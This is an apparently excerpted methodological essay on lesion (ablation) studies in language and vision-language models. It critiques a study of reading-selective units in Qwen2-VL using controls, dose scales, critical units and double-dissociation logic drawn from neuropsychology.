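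Because the lesions were spread evenly across layers, none did more harm just by falling on a sensitive layer. Their effects still differed greatly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the lesion of shared weights raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, while the language-specific lesions, which took the same share of each layer, left the model largely working. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Picking at random from the model's whole vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 152,000, so the model with lesioned shared weights did much worse than random.

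Lesions of the shared weights reduced the models' ability to predict brain activity by 60% on average. This is hard to interpret because a model that can no longer process language would presumably predict brain activity badly whatever it had lost. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that their random control makes general damage a less likely explanation, but the control matched only the lesion's size and spread, not how much it harmed the model. They suggest varying the size of each lesion and comparing lesions that damage language modelling equally overall.

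Spreading a targeted lesion evenly across layers can also distort it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that units responsive to subject-verb agreement were mostly in the final layers, and those responsive to ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies) in the early ones. Taking the same share from every layer would miss some of these units and include others that have little to do with the task. It is usually better to lesion the targeted units in whichever layers they occur and draw the random units from the same layers, as Honarmand and colleagues did. Neither method helps compare the decoder with the projection layer, which has no depth to spread a lesion over.

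### What takes the place of the lesioned value

The two common alternatives to zero ablation are mean ablation, which sets a unit's activation to its average over many inputs, and replacement (or resample) ablation, which sets it to its value on another input.

The risk that zeroing gives later layers an input unlike any in training depends on which layer is lesioned. In the decoder's MLP, neurons with strongly negative gate outputs already produce values near zero, so a single zeroed neuron is normal, although zeroing 163,000 neurons on every input is unusual. Zero has no special role among the projection layer's outputs, so zeroing them may do more general damage, for reasons unrelated to reading.

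Mean ablation keeps each unit at a typical value, but the combination can be unnatural. For example, two units that are never active together would both be held at half strength. Replacement ablation uses values that did occur together, at least among the lesioned units, but it adds information as well as removing it. If the input is "ablood" while the word units hold their values for "table", and the model answers that the word is real, it may be correctly classifying "table".

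Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They studied language models judging statements true or false, with each true statement paired with a false version. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a unit's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. Fixing the unit at $v$ then gives a dose of

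$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes exactly the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the unit its value for the other statement.

Suppose a unit is at 5.1 on a true statement and 4.9 on the false one. On the true statement, zeroing gives a dose of $2 \times 5 / (-0.2) = -50$. This pushes the unit fifty times as far from the midpoint as it naturally goes, in the direction that means "false". On the false statement the dose is +50, which exaggerates the correct answer. If a unit instead alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, zeroing gives a dose of zero, which is what most people mean by removing a signal. Mean ablation does better on average, but each pair of statements has its own midpoint, and pairs on which the unit's values differ only slightly can still get a very large dose.

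The choice of method matters for random controls too. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested seven language models on 67 grammatical phenomena and measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. They lesioned either the 1% of units most responsive to each phenomenon or a random 1%.

| Fall in accuracy | Top 1% of units | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|
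| Zero ablation | 7.61% | 1.68% |
| Mean ablation | 7.88% | 5.82% |

Mean ablation hardly changed the effect of lesioning the top units, but it made the random lesion more than three times as harmful. The gap between the two lesions shrank from about 6 points to 2.

This is surprising, since mean ablation is supposed to be the gentler method. The likely explanation is an unusual choice of mean. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers averaged over all units in all layers and set every lesioned unit to that one number, instead of giving each unit its own average. In five of the seven models the number was nearly zero, so the two methods were almost the same intervention and their effects correlated at 0.988 or above. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the mean was often far from zero.

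If the two methods did equal harm in those five models, almost all the extra harm from random lesions must come from Gemma and GPT-2, at an average of about 14 points each. The close agreement elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that zeroing is harmless. Repeating the test with each unit set to its own mean instead of zero would be more informative.

### Equal change or equal harm

Instead of counting units, a researcher could measure how much a lesion changes the vector that a layer passes on, relative to the vector's length:

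$$d = \frac{\lVert \tilde h - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

This puts layers of different widths on one scale, but it ignores what later layers do with the vector. For example, if the vector is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number, changing the vector to (9, 1) or to (10, 0) gives the same $d$. Only the second change does harm, because it removes the only number those layers use. Measuring the change near the model's output would help, but $d$ is nearly a measure of harm there, and it would be simpler to measure harm directly.

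The direct approach is to adjust each lesion until it does a fixed amount of harm on a neutral measure, such as the model's average error in predicting ordinary text. If $L_k(x)$ is the error after a lesion of size $x$ in layer $k$, and $L_0$ is the intact model's error, the researcher finds the size $x_k$ at which

$$L_k(x_k) = L_0 + \varepsilon$$

and compares reading scores at those sizes. This comes closest to what the comparison needs, because the general-damage hypothesis concerns lesions that leave the same remaining capacity $r$. The number of units no longer matters, and neither does their kind.

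For a vision-language model, however, performance on ordinary text is the wrong neutral measure, because lesions in the encoder or the projection layer don't affect it. The measure has to involve images but not reading or puzzles, so describing photographs that contain no writing might work. Even this measure could lead to a poor match. If a lesion impaired the model's handling of line drawings but not photographs, it would seem less severe than it was. It would then have to be made larger to match the other lesions, which would exaggerate its effect on the puzzles.

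Honarmand and colleagues used a version of this idea. In each type of layer they lesioned a "minimal subnetwork", by which they seem to mean the smallest set of top-ranked units that, when lesioned, brings reading below their 65% threshold. This matches the lesions by their harm to reading, which is sensible given how different the layers are. But the reading score then can't be used to compare the layers, so all the remaining evidence about them comes from the twelve puzzles. Using a third task only for matching would allow both scores to be compared across layers.

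### What random units control for

Comparing a lesioned model with the intact one shows whether the lesion did harm, and comparing it with models with random lesions of the same size shows whether the choice of units mattered. Neither comparison shows whether the harm was specific to one task. Suppose a targeted lesion lowers reading and puzzle scores by 30 points each, and random lesions lower both by 5. The chosen units are more important than average, but they are equally important to both tasks.

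In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to reproduce two language disorders that can follow brain damage: Broca's aphasia, in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. They trained a model further on transcripts from people with each disorder and ranked its components by how much they contributed to that training. They then lesioned the top-ranked components in the original model, either by zeroing their output or by overwriting their weights with random numbers. Overwriting does a different kind of damage, because the component still sends meaningless signals to the rest of the model.

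Both targeted lesions lowered scores on a clinical language test more than random lesions of the same size. But in OLMo, a standard model, the curves for the two disorders converged as the lesions grew, and the two sets of components had very similar profiles across grammatical tasks. The simplest explanation is that both rankings picked out components that matter for language in general.

In OLMoE, whose layers are divided into 64 "experts" of which only eight process any given token, the two curves did separate, with the Wernicke lesion lowering the score faster. Even there, the score is a single number that combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so the gap shows that one lesion was more severe. It can't show that the two were different in kind. (The researchers also give examples of the models' answers, which do look different, but they come from one prompt.)

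Random components are also a weak comparison when most of them do little. Removing an expert that the model rarely uses can have almost no effect, and any ranking by contribution will avoid such experts. Chance also matters a good deal, because a 2% lesion in a model with 16 layers of 64 experts removes only about 20 of them. A stricter control would match each chosen component with one from the same layer that is just as active overall but has no preference for the target task. In the reading study, the controls would be gate units that respond as strongly as the word-selective ones, but equally to words, faces and objects.

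The value of a random control also depends on lesion size. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their zero ablation at two other sizes.

| Share of units lesioned | Top units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 1% | 7.61% | 1.68% |
| 5% | 15.17% | 12.72% |

When 0.5% of units were lesioned, the chosen units did over five times as much harm as random ones, but at 5% they did only about 1.2 times as much. A large random lesion does so much general damage that choosing the units adds little, and a large targeted lesion has to include lower-ranked units. Testing only the 5% lesion would have given a much weaker result from the same models. These ratios are averages, and the effect varied widely between models. Lesioning the top 1% of units lowered Gemma's score by 20.91 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.76.

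The number of random lesions limits how strong the evidence from the comparison can be. A targeted lesion that was no different from a random one would still do the most harm one time in five against four random lesions, and one time in 21 against 20. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used four random lesions but repeated the comparison over many models and phenomena, which makes up for the small number. A study of one model and one ability needs at least 20 random lesions.

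### A few units that everything depends on

A random lesion of 6.89% will sometimes include a critical unit, like one of the three that Qin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-72B. How often this causes serious harm depends on whether losing a single critical unit is enough to cause it.

If any one of six critical units were enough to cripple the model, the chance of hitting at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0689)^6 \approx 35\%,$$

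so about seven in 20 random lesions would be disastrous. If the model failed only when three particular units were all gone, the chance would be $0.0689^3$, or about one in 3,000, and a researcher would probably never see it.

Qin and colleagues report the second pattern. Lesioning critical neurons one at a time did little, and performance collapsed suddenly when the whole set was gone. LLaVA was somewhere in between. When Lu and colleagues removed its five critical gate units one by one, its descriptions of cars got gradually worse over the first four, and it produced no coherent output after the fifth. So critical units could explain the erratic effects of random lesions in the reading study, but only if Qwen2-VL-72B has several units whose individual loss does serious harm. Someone could test this by searching for such units and checking whether the harmful random lesions included them.

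Critical units are also unevenly distributed across layers. Qin and colleagues found them mostly in the outer layers, and Lu and colleagues found them in LLaVA's second and second-to-last blocks. A lesion confined to the middle of a network would therefore tend to look more selective than one near either end, even if neither was related to the task. Excluding known critical units from both targeted and random lesions would remove this difference.

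The count for a model also depends on the search. InstructBLIP kept working until it had lost at least 1,000 units, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But they ranked its units with the gradient-based method, and they say their search doesn't guarantee the smallest set. Ranking by activity alone might have found a much smaller one.

### Backup components

A lesion can also do too little harm to reveal a component's role. If either of two components can do a job alone, lesioning only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither is involved. Researchers have repeatedly seen something like this, which they call self-repair, in language models, where other components seem to compensate after a lesion.

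Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is already present before the lesion. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons carried more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. Later components, which they call counterweights, partly opposed those neurons in the intact model. Within the natural range of doses, the contribution of such a component $r$ was close to a straight line:

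$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda, \qquad \gamma_r < 0.$$

For example, suppose the main neuron contributes 4 to the right answer, a counterweight contributes −1, and everything else contributes 2, for a total of 5. Removing the main neuron's signal also removes the counterweight's −1, so the total falls to 2. The total drops by only 3, although the neuron was contributing 4, so the counterweight appears to have compensated for part of the loss. Of 81 later components that the main neurons could influence, 52 behaved as counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. This evidence comes from one task and one answer position, so counterweights may not explain every case of self-repair.

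Lesions at different depths are harder to compare because later layers can compensate for earlier damage. After a lesion in the projection layer, 80 decoder blocks remain that could make up for some of the loss, whereas none remain after a lesion in the last block. A weak effect is therefore poorer evidence that a layer is unimportant if the layer is early in the network than if it is near the end.

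Compensation also affects how to interpret unimpaired performance on a control task. The word-selective units might normally help with visual puzzles, but other units might compensate once they are removed. The reading impairment would still be selective, but the units would not serve only reading. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to look for such compensation by first removing the components known to do a job, then measuring which previously unimportant ones have become important. In the reading study, that would mean keeping the word-selective units switched off and searching for other units whose removal now harms puzzle performance but did not in the intact model.

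## What does it mean when other layers show the same or an inverse pattern?

Honarmand and colleagues found a selective reading impairment in only one of the four types of layer they lesioned. In the other three, scores on the RAVEN puzzles fell faster than scores on ROAR, the reading test. They used this result mainly to decide where the reading units were. It also suggests that the impairment wasn't just general damage, because if reading were simply the model's most fragile ability, ROAR scores should have fallen faster in all four types.

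### Three layers where the puzzles suffered more

The three were the attention outputs of the vision encoder, the projection layer, and the attention outputs of the decoder. In each, the researchers lesioned a growing share of the units and plotted both scores against the size of the lesion. RAVEN scores fell faster in all three. The researchers call the result for self-attention an "inverse effect", which might mean that those layers matter more for the puzzles than for reading. This description probably covers both the encoder and decoder lesions, since both were in self-attention, but not the projection layer. The paper shows these results as curves with 95% confidence intervals, but its text gives no figures for them and no test of the difference between the tasks.

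Lesions in all four types of layer substantially impaired reading, so reading depends on all of them. The decoder's MLPs stood out because lesions there spared puzzle-solving. In Teuber's terms, this is evidence that the MLP units are dedicated to reading, but much weaker evidence that reading is localised in them.

The researchers presumably ranked the units in the other layers the same way as in the MLPs, though this isn't entirely clear. If so, the localiser picked out units in the vision encoder that respond to words but matter more for puzzles, which would be a reason to doubt that a high rank indicates a reading unit in any layer. If they chose the units some other way, the comparison can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the selection method.

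The paper also reports no random-unit control for these three layers. Its random lesions were either in the decoder's MLPs or spread over the whole network. The comparison between layers comes from one model, Qwen2-VL, in which lesions to the decoder's self-attention and to its MLPs had opposite effects. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the lesion covered both together, and in PixTral-12B, the reported lesion was in the MLPs alone.

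Some of the faster decline on RAVEN would occur even if both abilities were equally damaged, because a guess is right half the time on ROAR and a fifth of the time on RAVEN. Suppose the intact model scores 92% on both. When its ROAR score has dropped to 65%, the share of words it can judge without guessing has fallen from 84% to 30%. If the share of puzzles it can solve without guessing fell in the same proportion, its RAVEN score would drop to about 46%. The pattern is inverse only if the RAVEN score falls below that.

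### If reading failed first everywhere

Suppose that reading had instead failed first in all four types of layer. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) found a similar pattern in an encoder-decoder network that repeats words. The study switched off the network's hidden units one at a time and compared its errors on real and made-up words. Whether the unit was in the encoder or the decoder, the lesioned network made more errors on made-up words, though the two error rates were usually close. Two units did far more harm than the rest, and losing one of them raised the error rate to as much as 80% on both kinds of word.

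Almost any damage will probably impair performance on made-up words first, because the network can't rely on having learned them. If damaging other layers has the same effect, it would be odd to conclude that every unit in the network specialises in made-up words.

But a task can also fail before others whichever layer is lesioned because the units it depends on are spread across layers. Reading text in an image requires the encoder to detect letter shapes and the decoder to distinguish words from other strings, and each could contain units that serve reading in particular.

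Random lesions within each layer can separate the two explanations. For example, a random lesion in the encoder might leave RAVEN at 70% and ROAR at 75%. If reading is merely fragile, a lesion of word-selective units that leaves RAVEN at 70% should also leave ROAR at about 75%. If the encoder has its own reading units, ROAR should be clearly lower, perhaps 60%. Each layer needs its own comparison, because a task can be fragile in one layer and robust in another.

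### If both tasks decline together

When a lesion lowers both scores together, the two tasks probably share whatever it damaged. This is expected in the early layers of a vision-language model, because reading and puzzle-solving both need a usable image and may rely on different computations only in the decoder.

But neuropsychologists are wary of this inference. Davies explains that two separate components can lie so close together in the brain that almost any injury to one also damages the other. The patient then loses both abilities, even though they share nothing. Similarly, units for reading and units for puzzles could be interleaved in one layer, and a random lesion would then hit both sets in proportion.

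A lesion guided by the word localiser ought to separate them, but might not, because the localiser compares words with scrambled words, faces and objects, none of which looks much like a puzzle grid. A unit that responds to a row of small, separate shapes could rank high for words and also help with the panels of a puzzle.

The remedy is to use a second localiser on the same layer to find units that respond more to grids of shapes than to words. If lesioning the two sets has opposite effects, the layer contains separate units mixed together. If both lesions lower both scores equally, a shared resource becomes much more likely.

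### If the puzzles fail first

Lashley's rats failed the complex maze before the simple one wherever the damage was. If damage to one region had made them fail the simple maze while they could still run the complex one, maze difficulty could not have explained both results. Similarly, an inverse pattern in a network shows that reading is not the more fragile task under every kind of damage.

Greater harm to puzzles doesn't show that the lesioned layer is specialised for them. Besides the difference in guessing rates, the lesions may be unequal, because zeroing one coordinate of an attention output is a different operation from silencing an MLP neuron. Randomly lesioning attention outputs would show whether any such damage harms puzzles more.

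Solving the puzzles might also actually require attention. A RAVEN item is a grid of panels with five candidate answers, and solving it means comparing shapes in distant parts of the image. Attention is the only part of a block that moves information between positions. A ROAR item is a single short string, such as "ablood", and the hard part is knowing whether it is a word, which depends on knowledge stored in the model's weights during training. Honarmand and colleagues make a related point about their own result, citing earlier studies that found knowledge-specific selectivity in MLP layers.

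A simpler visual task could test this explanation. The task could be to classify two shapes in opposite corners of an image as matching or different. This requires comparing distant parts of the image but no reasoning about patterns, and like ROAR, it has two possible answers. If attention lesions impaired this task more than reading, the inverse pattern would be hard to attribute to guessing or to something peculiar about RAVEN.

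An inverse pattern also doesn't show that a layer has no parts specific to reading. The lesions in *Dyslexify* were also in vision encoders, but they removed whole attention heads. *Dyslexify* presents the resulting "dyslexic" CLIP models as replacements for the originals wherever resisting misleading text matters more than recognising text, so much of the models' other vision evidently survived. The lesion of Qwen2-VL's encoder had the opposite tendency. The kind of unit lesioned may explain the contrast, although CLIP is also a different model. Every coordinate of an attention output mixes contributions from all the heads, so lesioning coordinates couldn't damage a few text-reading heads without also damaging the others.

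### If nothing changes

In the reading study, lesions to each of the four types of layer impaired at least one task, but smaller lesions or lesions in other models might impair neither. In that case, the layer could be irrelevant to both tasks, the lesion could be too small, or the test items could be too easy to reveal the damage. A researcher can check by enlarging the lesion or by finding a third task that it impairs. If lesions of any size impair no task, either the layer is unimportant or other parts of the network can compensate for its loss.

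Back-ups can hide a component's role, but they can also produce a double dissociation between two tasks that normally use exactly the same components. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines two people who write on blackboards and pick fruit, normally standing up and using the right hand for both. One injures the right hand and can no longer write, but picks fruit with the left. The other injures both legs and can no longer pick fruit, but writes sitting down. The double dissociation is perfect, but it arises only because each task has a substitute for a different part of the body.

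Neuropsychologists usually assume that an injury can remove components of the mind but not add new ones. Davies, following Max Coltheart, calls this the subtractivity assumption. A lesioned network satisfies it more strictly than a brain does, because nobody retrains the network, so it cannot learn a replacement. But under this assumption intact components can still take over a job, as the left hand does when the right is injured. If the network can still solve puzzles after an MLP lesion, other units may have taken over.

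### Reversals in the published numbers

Unlike the patterns so far, which compare two tasks after the same lesion, reversed association compares two lesions on each task separately. This avoids most of the problems with unequal tests. These are the published changes as percentages of the intact scores, assuming the more likely interpretation of "normalized accuracy".

| | ROAR | RAVEN | Kempler |
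|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random units in the decoder MLPs | 79 | 79 | 87 |
| Word-selective units in the decoder MLPs | 68 | about 100 | 110 |

ROAR and RAVEN scores both fall from the intact model to the random lesion. ROAR then falls by another 11 from the random lesion to the word-selective lesion, while RAVEN rises by about 21. This is a reversed association as Dunn and Kirsner define it, so no single rising curve passes through all three points. If the figures are really percentage points, the order of the scores and the conclusion stay the same.

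ROAR and Kempler show the same reversal, but RAVEN and Kempler do not. The random lesion lowered scores on both RAVEN and Kempler, and the word-selective lesion lowered neither. One quantity could therefore account for these two control tasks, and only reading requires a second.

Sampling error is more of a problem. The published p-values for the random lesions imply a standard error of about 6.8 on ROAR and 7 on RAVEN. The difference between the two lesions is therefore about three standard errors on RAVEN but only 1.6 on ROAR:

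$$\frac{32 - 21}{6.8} \approx 1.6.$$

That corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.06. A reversal requires both differences to be real, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for the weaker difference, whose p-value here is just above the usual 0.05 cut-off.

Another published p-value allows a check. Honarmand and colleagues also tested whether the random lesions took ROAR below the 65% threshold, and the p-value of about 0.87 implies an average roughly 1.16 standard errors above it. Working backwards gives estimated ROAR scores of 91% to 94% for the intact model, about 72% or 73% for the randomly lesioned models, and about 62% for the models with the word-selective lesion. These estimates barely depend on how "normalized" is interpreted, and they put the difference between the two lesions at 10 or 11 percentage points, again about 1.6 standard errors.

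This calculation accounts only for variation between lesions, not for the choice of test items or the risk that averaging over very uneven random lesions created the reversal. Any single random lesion that left ROAR above 68 and RAVEN clearly below 100 would form a reversal with the word-selective lesion without averaging, and a researcher could retest the network with that lesion on new words and puzzles.

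The comparison between layers offers another reversal, this time without random lesions. The MLP lesion left ROAR, the reading test, at about 62% and did not lower RAVEN, the puzzle test. A lesion of the attention outputs slightly too small to bring ROAR down to 65% would leave reading better than the MLP lesion did, but puzzle-solving worse if RAVEN had already fallen. Such lesions should be easy to find on the published curves, since RAVEN fell faster than ROAR when the attention outputs were lesioned.

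Different guessing rates can't produce this reversal, because it compares ROAR only with ROAR and RAVEN only with RAVEN. Different numbers of lesioned units can't produce it either, because if general damage explained everything, lesions of any size in any layer would fall on the same rising curve. Twelve puzzles might be enough if the drop was large. A drop from 11 correct answers to 4 is very unlikely to be a fluke, though a drop from 11 to 10 could be.

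This is probably the study's best evidence against a single shared capacity. It suggests that damaging MLPs has different effects from damaging attention. That could be true even if the word-selective units were no different from their neighbours, or if zeroing gates and zeroing attention outputs were two forms of general damage, like the two in Bullinaria's simulations. The researchers make a different claim, that the word-selective units themselves are special, and it still depends on the comparison with random units in the same layers, where the difference on ROAR is only 1.6 standard errors.

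### Two quantities in one network

Even a well-established reversal would not show that the model has one module for reading and another for puzzles. The best-known counterexample is a network that David Plaut lesioned in 1995. It had learned to read 40 words aloud via their meanings. One set of connections led from a word's spelling, through a layer of hidden units, to units representing features of its meaning. A second set ran from the meaning units to a "clean-up" layer and back. According to Davies, the first pathway produced a rough meaning, and the second gradually refined it.

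Removing 20% of the connections from the spelling units to the hidden units severely impaired performance on abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Yet the network used all the connections for both kinds of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the clean-up pathway, which had learned to complete their richer patterns, while abstract words had fewer features and relied more on an accurate first approximation.

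Bullinaria accepts this result and sees no conflict with the view that large distributed networks need modules to produce double dissociations. The two sites contribute in different degrees to the two kinds of word, and the only dispute is whether to call the sites modules. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word. This seems like good advice for a lesion study of a language model, because a difference in degree is enough for selective impairment.

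More troublingly, random damage to either site in Plaut's network could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost, as Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. They looked for the same effect in a simpler network with no hidden layer. Spelling units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random.

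After damage to the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 copies of the network did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always impaired performance on concrete words more.

The first result is less dramatic than it sounds, because Malharin and colleagues counted a deficit whenever a network's output was further from the correct meaning for one kind of word than for the other, however small the difference. If 100 networks vary around equal performance, some will do worse on one kind of word and some on the other by chance. Their definition also compares the two kinds of word within one network, so it doesn't guarantee a reversal between networks.

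Small numbers probably explain much of the scatter. The words have three or four letters, and the network seems to have one spelling unit for each letter in each position. A meaning unit would then receive at most four direct signals from the spelling of a word, and losing one of them could change its output considerably. Signals from more than a hundred other meaning units average out much better, which would explain why damaging those connections had more consistent effects. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so small numbers may have affected that network's results too. When lesions at one site produce opposite patterns, that may be another small-network artefact of the kind Bullinaria described.

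Real models are much larger, but a few critical units can have a similar effect. If one random lesion in a layer harms reading more than puzzles and another does the reverse, the layer might contain two mechanisms, or the lesions might have hit different critical units. A single lesion in each layer can't distinguish these possibilities. A layer's pattern is informative only if most lesions in that layer produce it.

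A reversal can occur without two pathways. Davies describes simulations by Christopher Kello and colleagues, who trained a network and then changed a single factor that multiplied the total input to every hidden unit. In the trained network, this factor was in the middle of its range. Lowering it harmed exceptional items, such as irregular words, more than new ones, while raising it harmed new items more.

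Lesions might accidentally change the size of later activity, because removing mostly positive contributions lowers the totals that later units receive and removing mostly negative ones raises them. The rescaling step in each transformer block should undo part of this effect, but perhaps not all of it. If lesions in two layers produce opposite patterns, a researcher could check whether they changed the size of later activity in opposite directions, and whether correcting the size removes the difference.

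### A small difference in a shared system

Chater offers a simpler objection. Two tasks may share almost all their machinery, except for one tiny component needed only for task A and another needed only for task B. Damage to either component then produces an extreme dissociation. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. A scientist who knew nothing about anatomy might wrongly infer that the body has separate systems for digesting the two foods.

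The special components don't have to serve only one task either. A javelin thrower and a shot-putter can get blisters on different parts of the throwing hand. Each then struggles with one sport but manages the other, although both sports use the whole hand.

The reading lesion removed about 163,000 units, or 6.89% of the decoder's MLP units, and a small subset of them could have caused the entire reading deficit. Apart from that subset, the model might process reading and puzzle-solving almost identically. The deficit would still be selective, and the discovery might still be useful, but "reading-selective subnetwork" would be a misleading name for all the removed units.

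In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated the problem on the 6502, a microprocessor in early Atari games consoles whose design engineers understand completely. They removed transistors one at a time from a simulation of the chip and checked whether it could still start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Some removals stopped all three games, some had no effect, and others stopped only one. The transistors whose removal stopped only one game carry out elementary operations, such as parts of an addition, and are not specific to any game. One game happened to depend on an operation that the others could do without. The usual logic of lesion studies would wrongly classify the transistors needed only for *Donkey Kong* as *Donkey Kong* transistors.

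The transistors' effects were real and perfectly repeatable, so better statistics would not have helped. Jonas and Kording had described the chip's behaviour in terms of games, but the chip isn't organised by game. Similarly, "reading" may not match how a language model is organised. The lesioned units might do something more basic that is needed for lexical decision but not for twelve visual puzzles, such as matching a short sequence against stored sequences.

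### The best explanation rather than the only one

Davies accepts that double dissociation does not logically imply separate modules, and denies that competent neuropsychologists ever thought it did. Like most scientific evidence, a double dissociation can make some explanations more probable than others without entailing any of them.

Let $T_1$ be the theory that one system performs both tasks, $T_2$ the theory that each has its own, and $D$ the double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

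$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

The first fraction on the right measures how far the evidence shifts the balance. A counterexample such as Plaut's network shows that $P(D \mid T_1)$ is above zero, but the size of the shift depends on how large that probability is.

Davies takes an estimate from a 2006 experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow. They trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses and lesioned it 13,720 times, removing a random 1% of its connections each time. They counted an ability as intact if it kept at least 95% of its normal performance, and as impaired if it kept no more than 50%. By this standard, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one lesion did the opposite. The chance that two lesions picked at random would form a double dissociation is therefore

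$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million.}$$

A double dissociation between two lesions chosen in advance would be strong evidence against this kind of network, as long as a network with two routes produced double dissociations more often. But someone who ran all 13,720 lesions and reported the best pair would be certain to find one, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on how many lesions the researcher compared. Honarmand and colleagues compared only four types of layer, so their search was small.

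The lopsided count also matters. Plunkett and Bandelow suggest that damage to a two-route system should produce the two deficits in more equal numbers. For the reading study, the proportion of lesions favouring each task in each layer would therefore be more informative than one striking example of each.

Davies also shows why the location of the damage matters, using an imaginary brain with two regions. Under $T_1$, both tasks depend on the whole brain, and a double dissociation has a probability of 0.001 wherever the lesions are. Under $T_2$, there is an even chance that the two systems are also spread over the whole brain, in which case the probability is again 0.001. Otherwise, each system has its own region, and the probability of a double dissociation is 0.1 if two patients have lesions in different regions and zero if they have them in the same one.

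If we don't know where the lesions are, and they are equally likely to be in the same region or in different regions, the double dissociation has an average probability of 0.0255 under $T_2$ and favours $T_2$ by a factor of 25.5. If we know the lesions are in different regions, the probability rises to 0.0505 and the factor to 50.5.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real advantage, which researchers who lesion networks always have because they choose the location. Davies also has to assume that the two systems are more likely to be in the same places in both patients than to have swapped. If a swap were equally likely, knowing the locations would add nothing, and the factor would go back to 25.5. Researchers who lesion copies of the same network don't need this assumption, because the systems are in the same places in every copy.

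However, the calculation compares only two theories. It assumes that damage has the same effect everywhere under $T_1$, but in Plaut's network one system performs both tasks and the location of the damage still matters. Davies warns that evidence can favour a theory over one competitor without favouring it over the rest, and thinks the main contribution of network simulations is to add serious competitors.

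In the reading study, one possible explanation is that the decoder's MLPs contain a reading subnetwork. Another is that MLPs store knowledge about words while attention compares parts of an image, so damage to each harms the task that needs it more. The second explanation accounts for the contrast between layers without assuming that any units are reserved for reading, and it agrees with earlier findings about MLPs. It is weaker when units within the MLPs are compared. If knowledge about words were spread evenly over those layers, lesioning word-selective units should harm reading no more than lesioning random ones. A larger set of random lesions could test this.

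## Does testing every lesion against every task settle the question?

Honarmand and colleagues searched Qwen2-VL for units that respond to words, but not for units that matter to the puzzles. In a fuller design, the researcher finds the most important units for each task, lesions each set in turn, and tests the network on all the tasks after every lesion. Three tasks give a table of nine losses, with a row for each lesion and a column for each task. Each lesion also serves as a control for the others, and a stricter one than a lesion of random units, because every set contains units that matter for one of the tasks.

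### Three parts of a loss

Let $L_{ij}$ be the fall in the score on task $j$ after lesion $i$. A simple model splits it into three parts:

$$L_{ij} = a_i + b_j + c_{ij}.$$

The severity $a_i$ is the harm lesion $i$ does to tasks in general, and the fragility $b_j$ is the harm lesions in general do to task $j$. The specific part $c_{ij}$ is any extra harm lesion $i$ does to task $j$. General damage can produce the first two parts, so only the specific part is a sign of selective impairment.

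In the invented example below, lesion severity is 5 for the reading units, 20 for the puzzle units and 10 for the arithmetic units. Task fragility is 15 for reading, 5 for puzzles and 0 for arithmetic. The only specific effect is an extra 12-point loss on reading when the reading units are lesioned.

| Units lesioned | Loss on reading | Loss on puzzles | Loss on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading units | 5 + 15 + 12 = 32 | 10 | 5 |
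| Puzzle units | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| Arithmetic units | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The largest loss in the table, 35 points, is entirely general damage. The first row alone isn't enough to find the specific damage because reading suffers most after every lesion, and neither is the first column because the lesion of the puzzle units harms every task more.

Combining the two comparisons works. The lesion of the reading units costs reading 22 points more than puzzles, and the lesion of the puzzle units costs reading 10 points more than puzzles. Severity cancels within each row, and fragility cancels when we subtract one row from the other:

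$$(32 - 10) - (35 - 25) = 12.$$

With only two lesions and two tasks, we couldn't tell which cell the 12 points came from, because the answer would be the same if the puzzle units had instead done 12 points of specific harm to puzzles. The third lesion and the third task resolve this. Every comparison of this kind that includes the effect of the reading units on reading gives 12 (or −12, depending on the order of subtraction), and all the others give zero. For example, the puzzle and arithmetic units give $(25 - 20) - (15 - 10) = 0$.

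A standard analysis of variance would estimate the specific part in that cell at about 5.3 points instead of 12. It requires the specific parts in each row and column to add up to zero, so it attributes some of the 12 points to severity and fragility. The specific part therefore depends on which other lesions and tasks are in the table. If all the tasks were reading tests, an impairment specific to reading would look like severity.

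### Points or ratios

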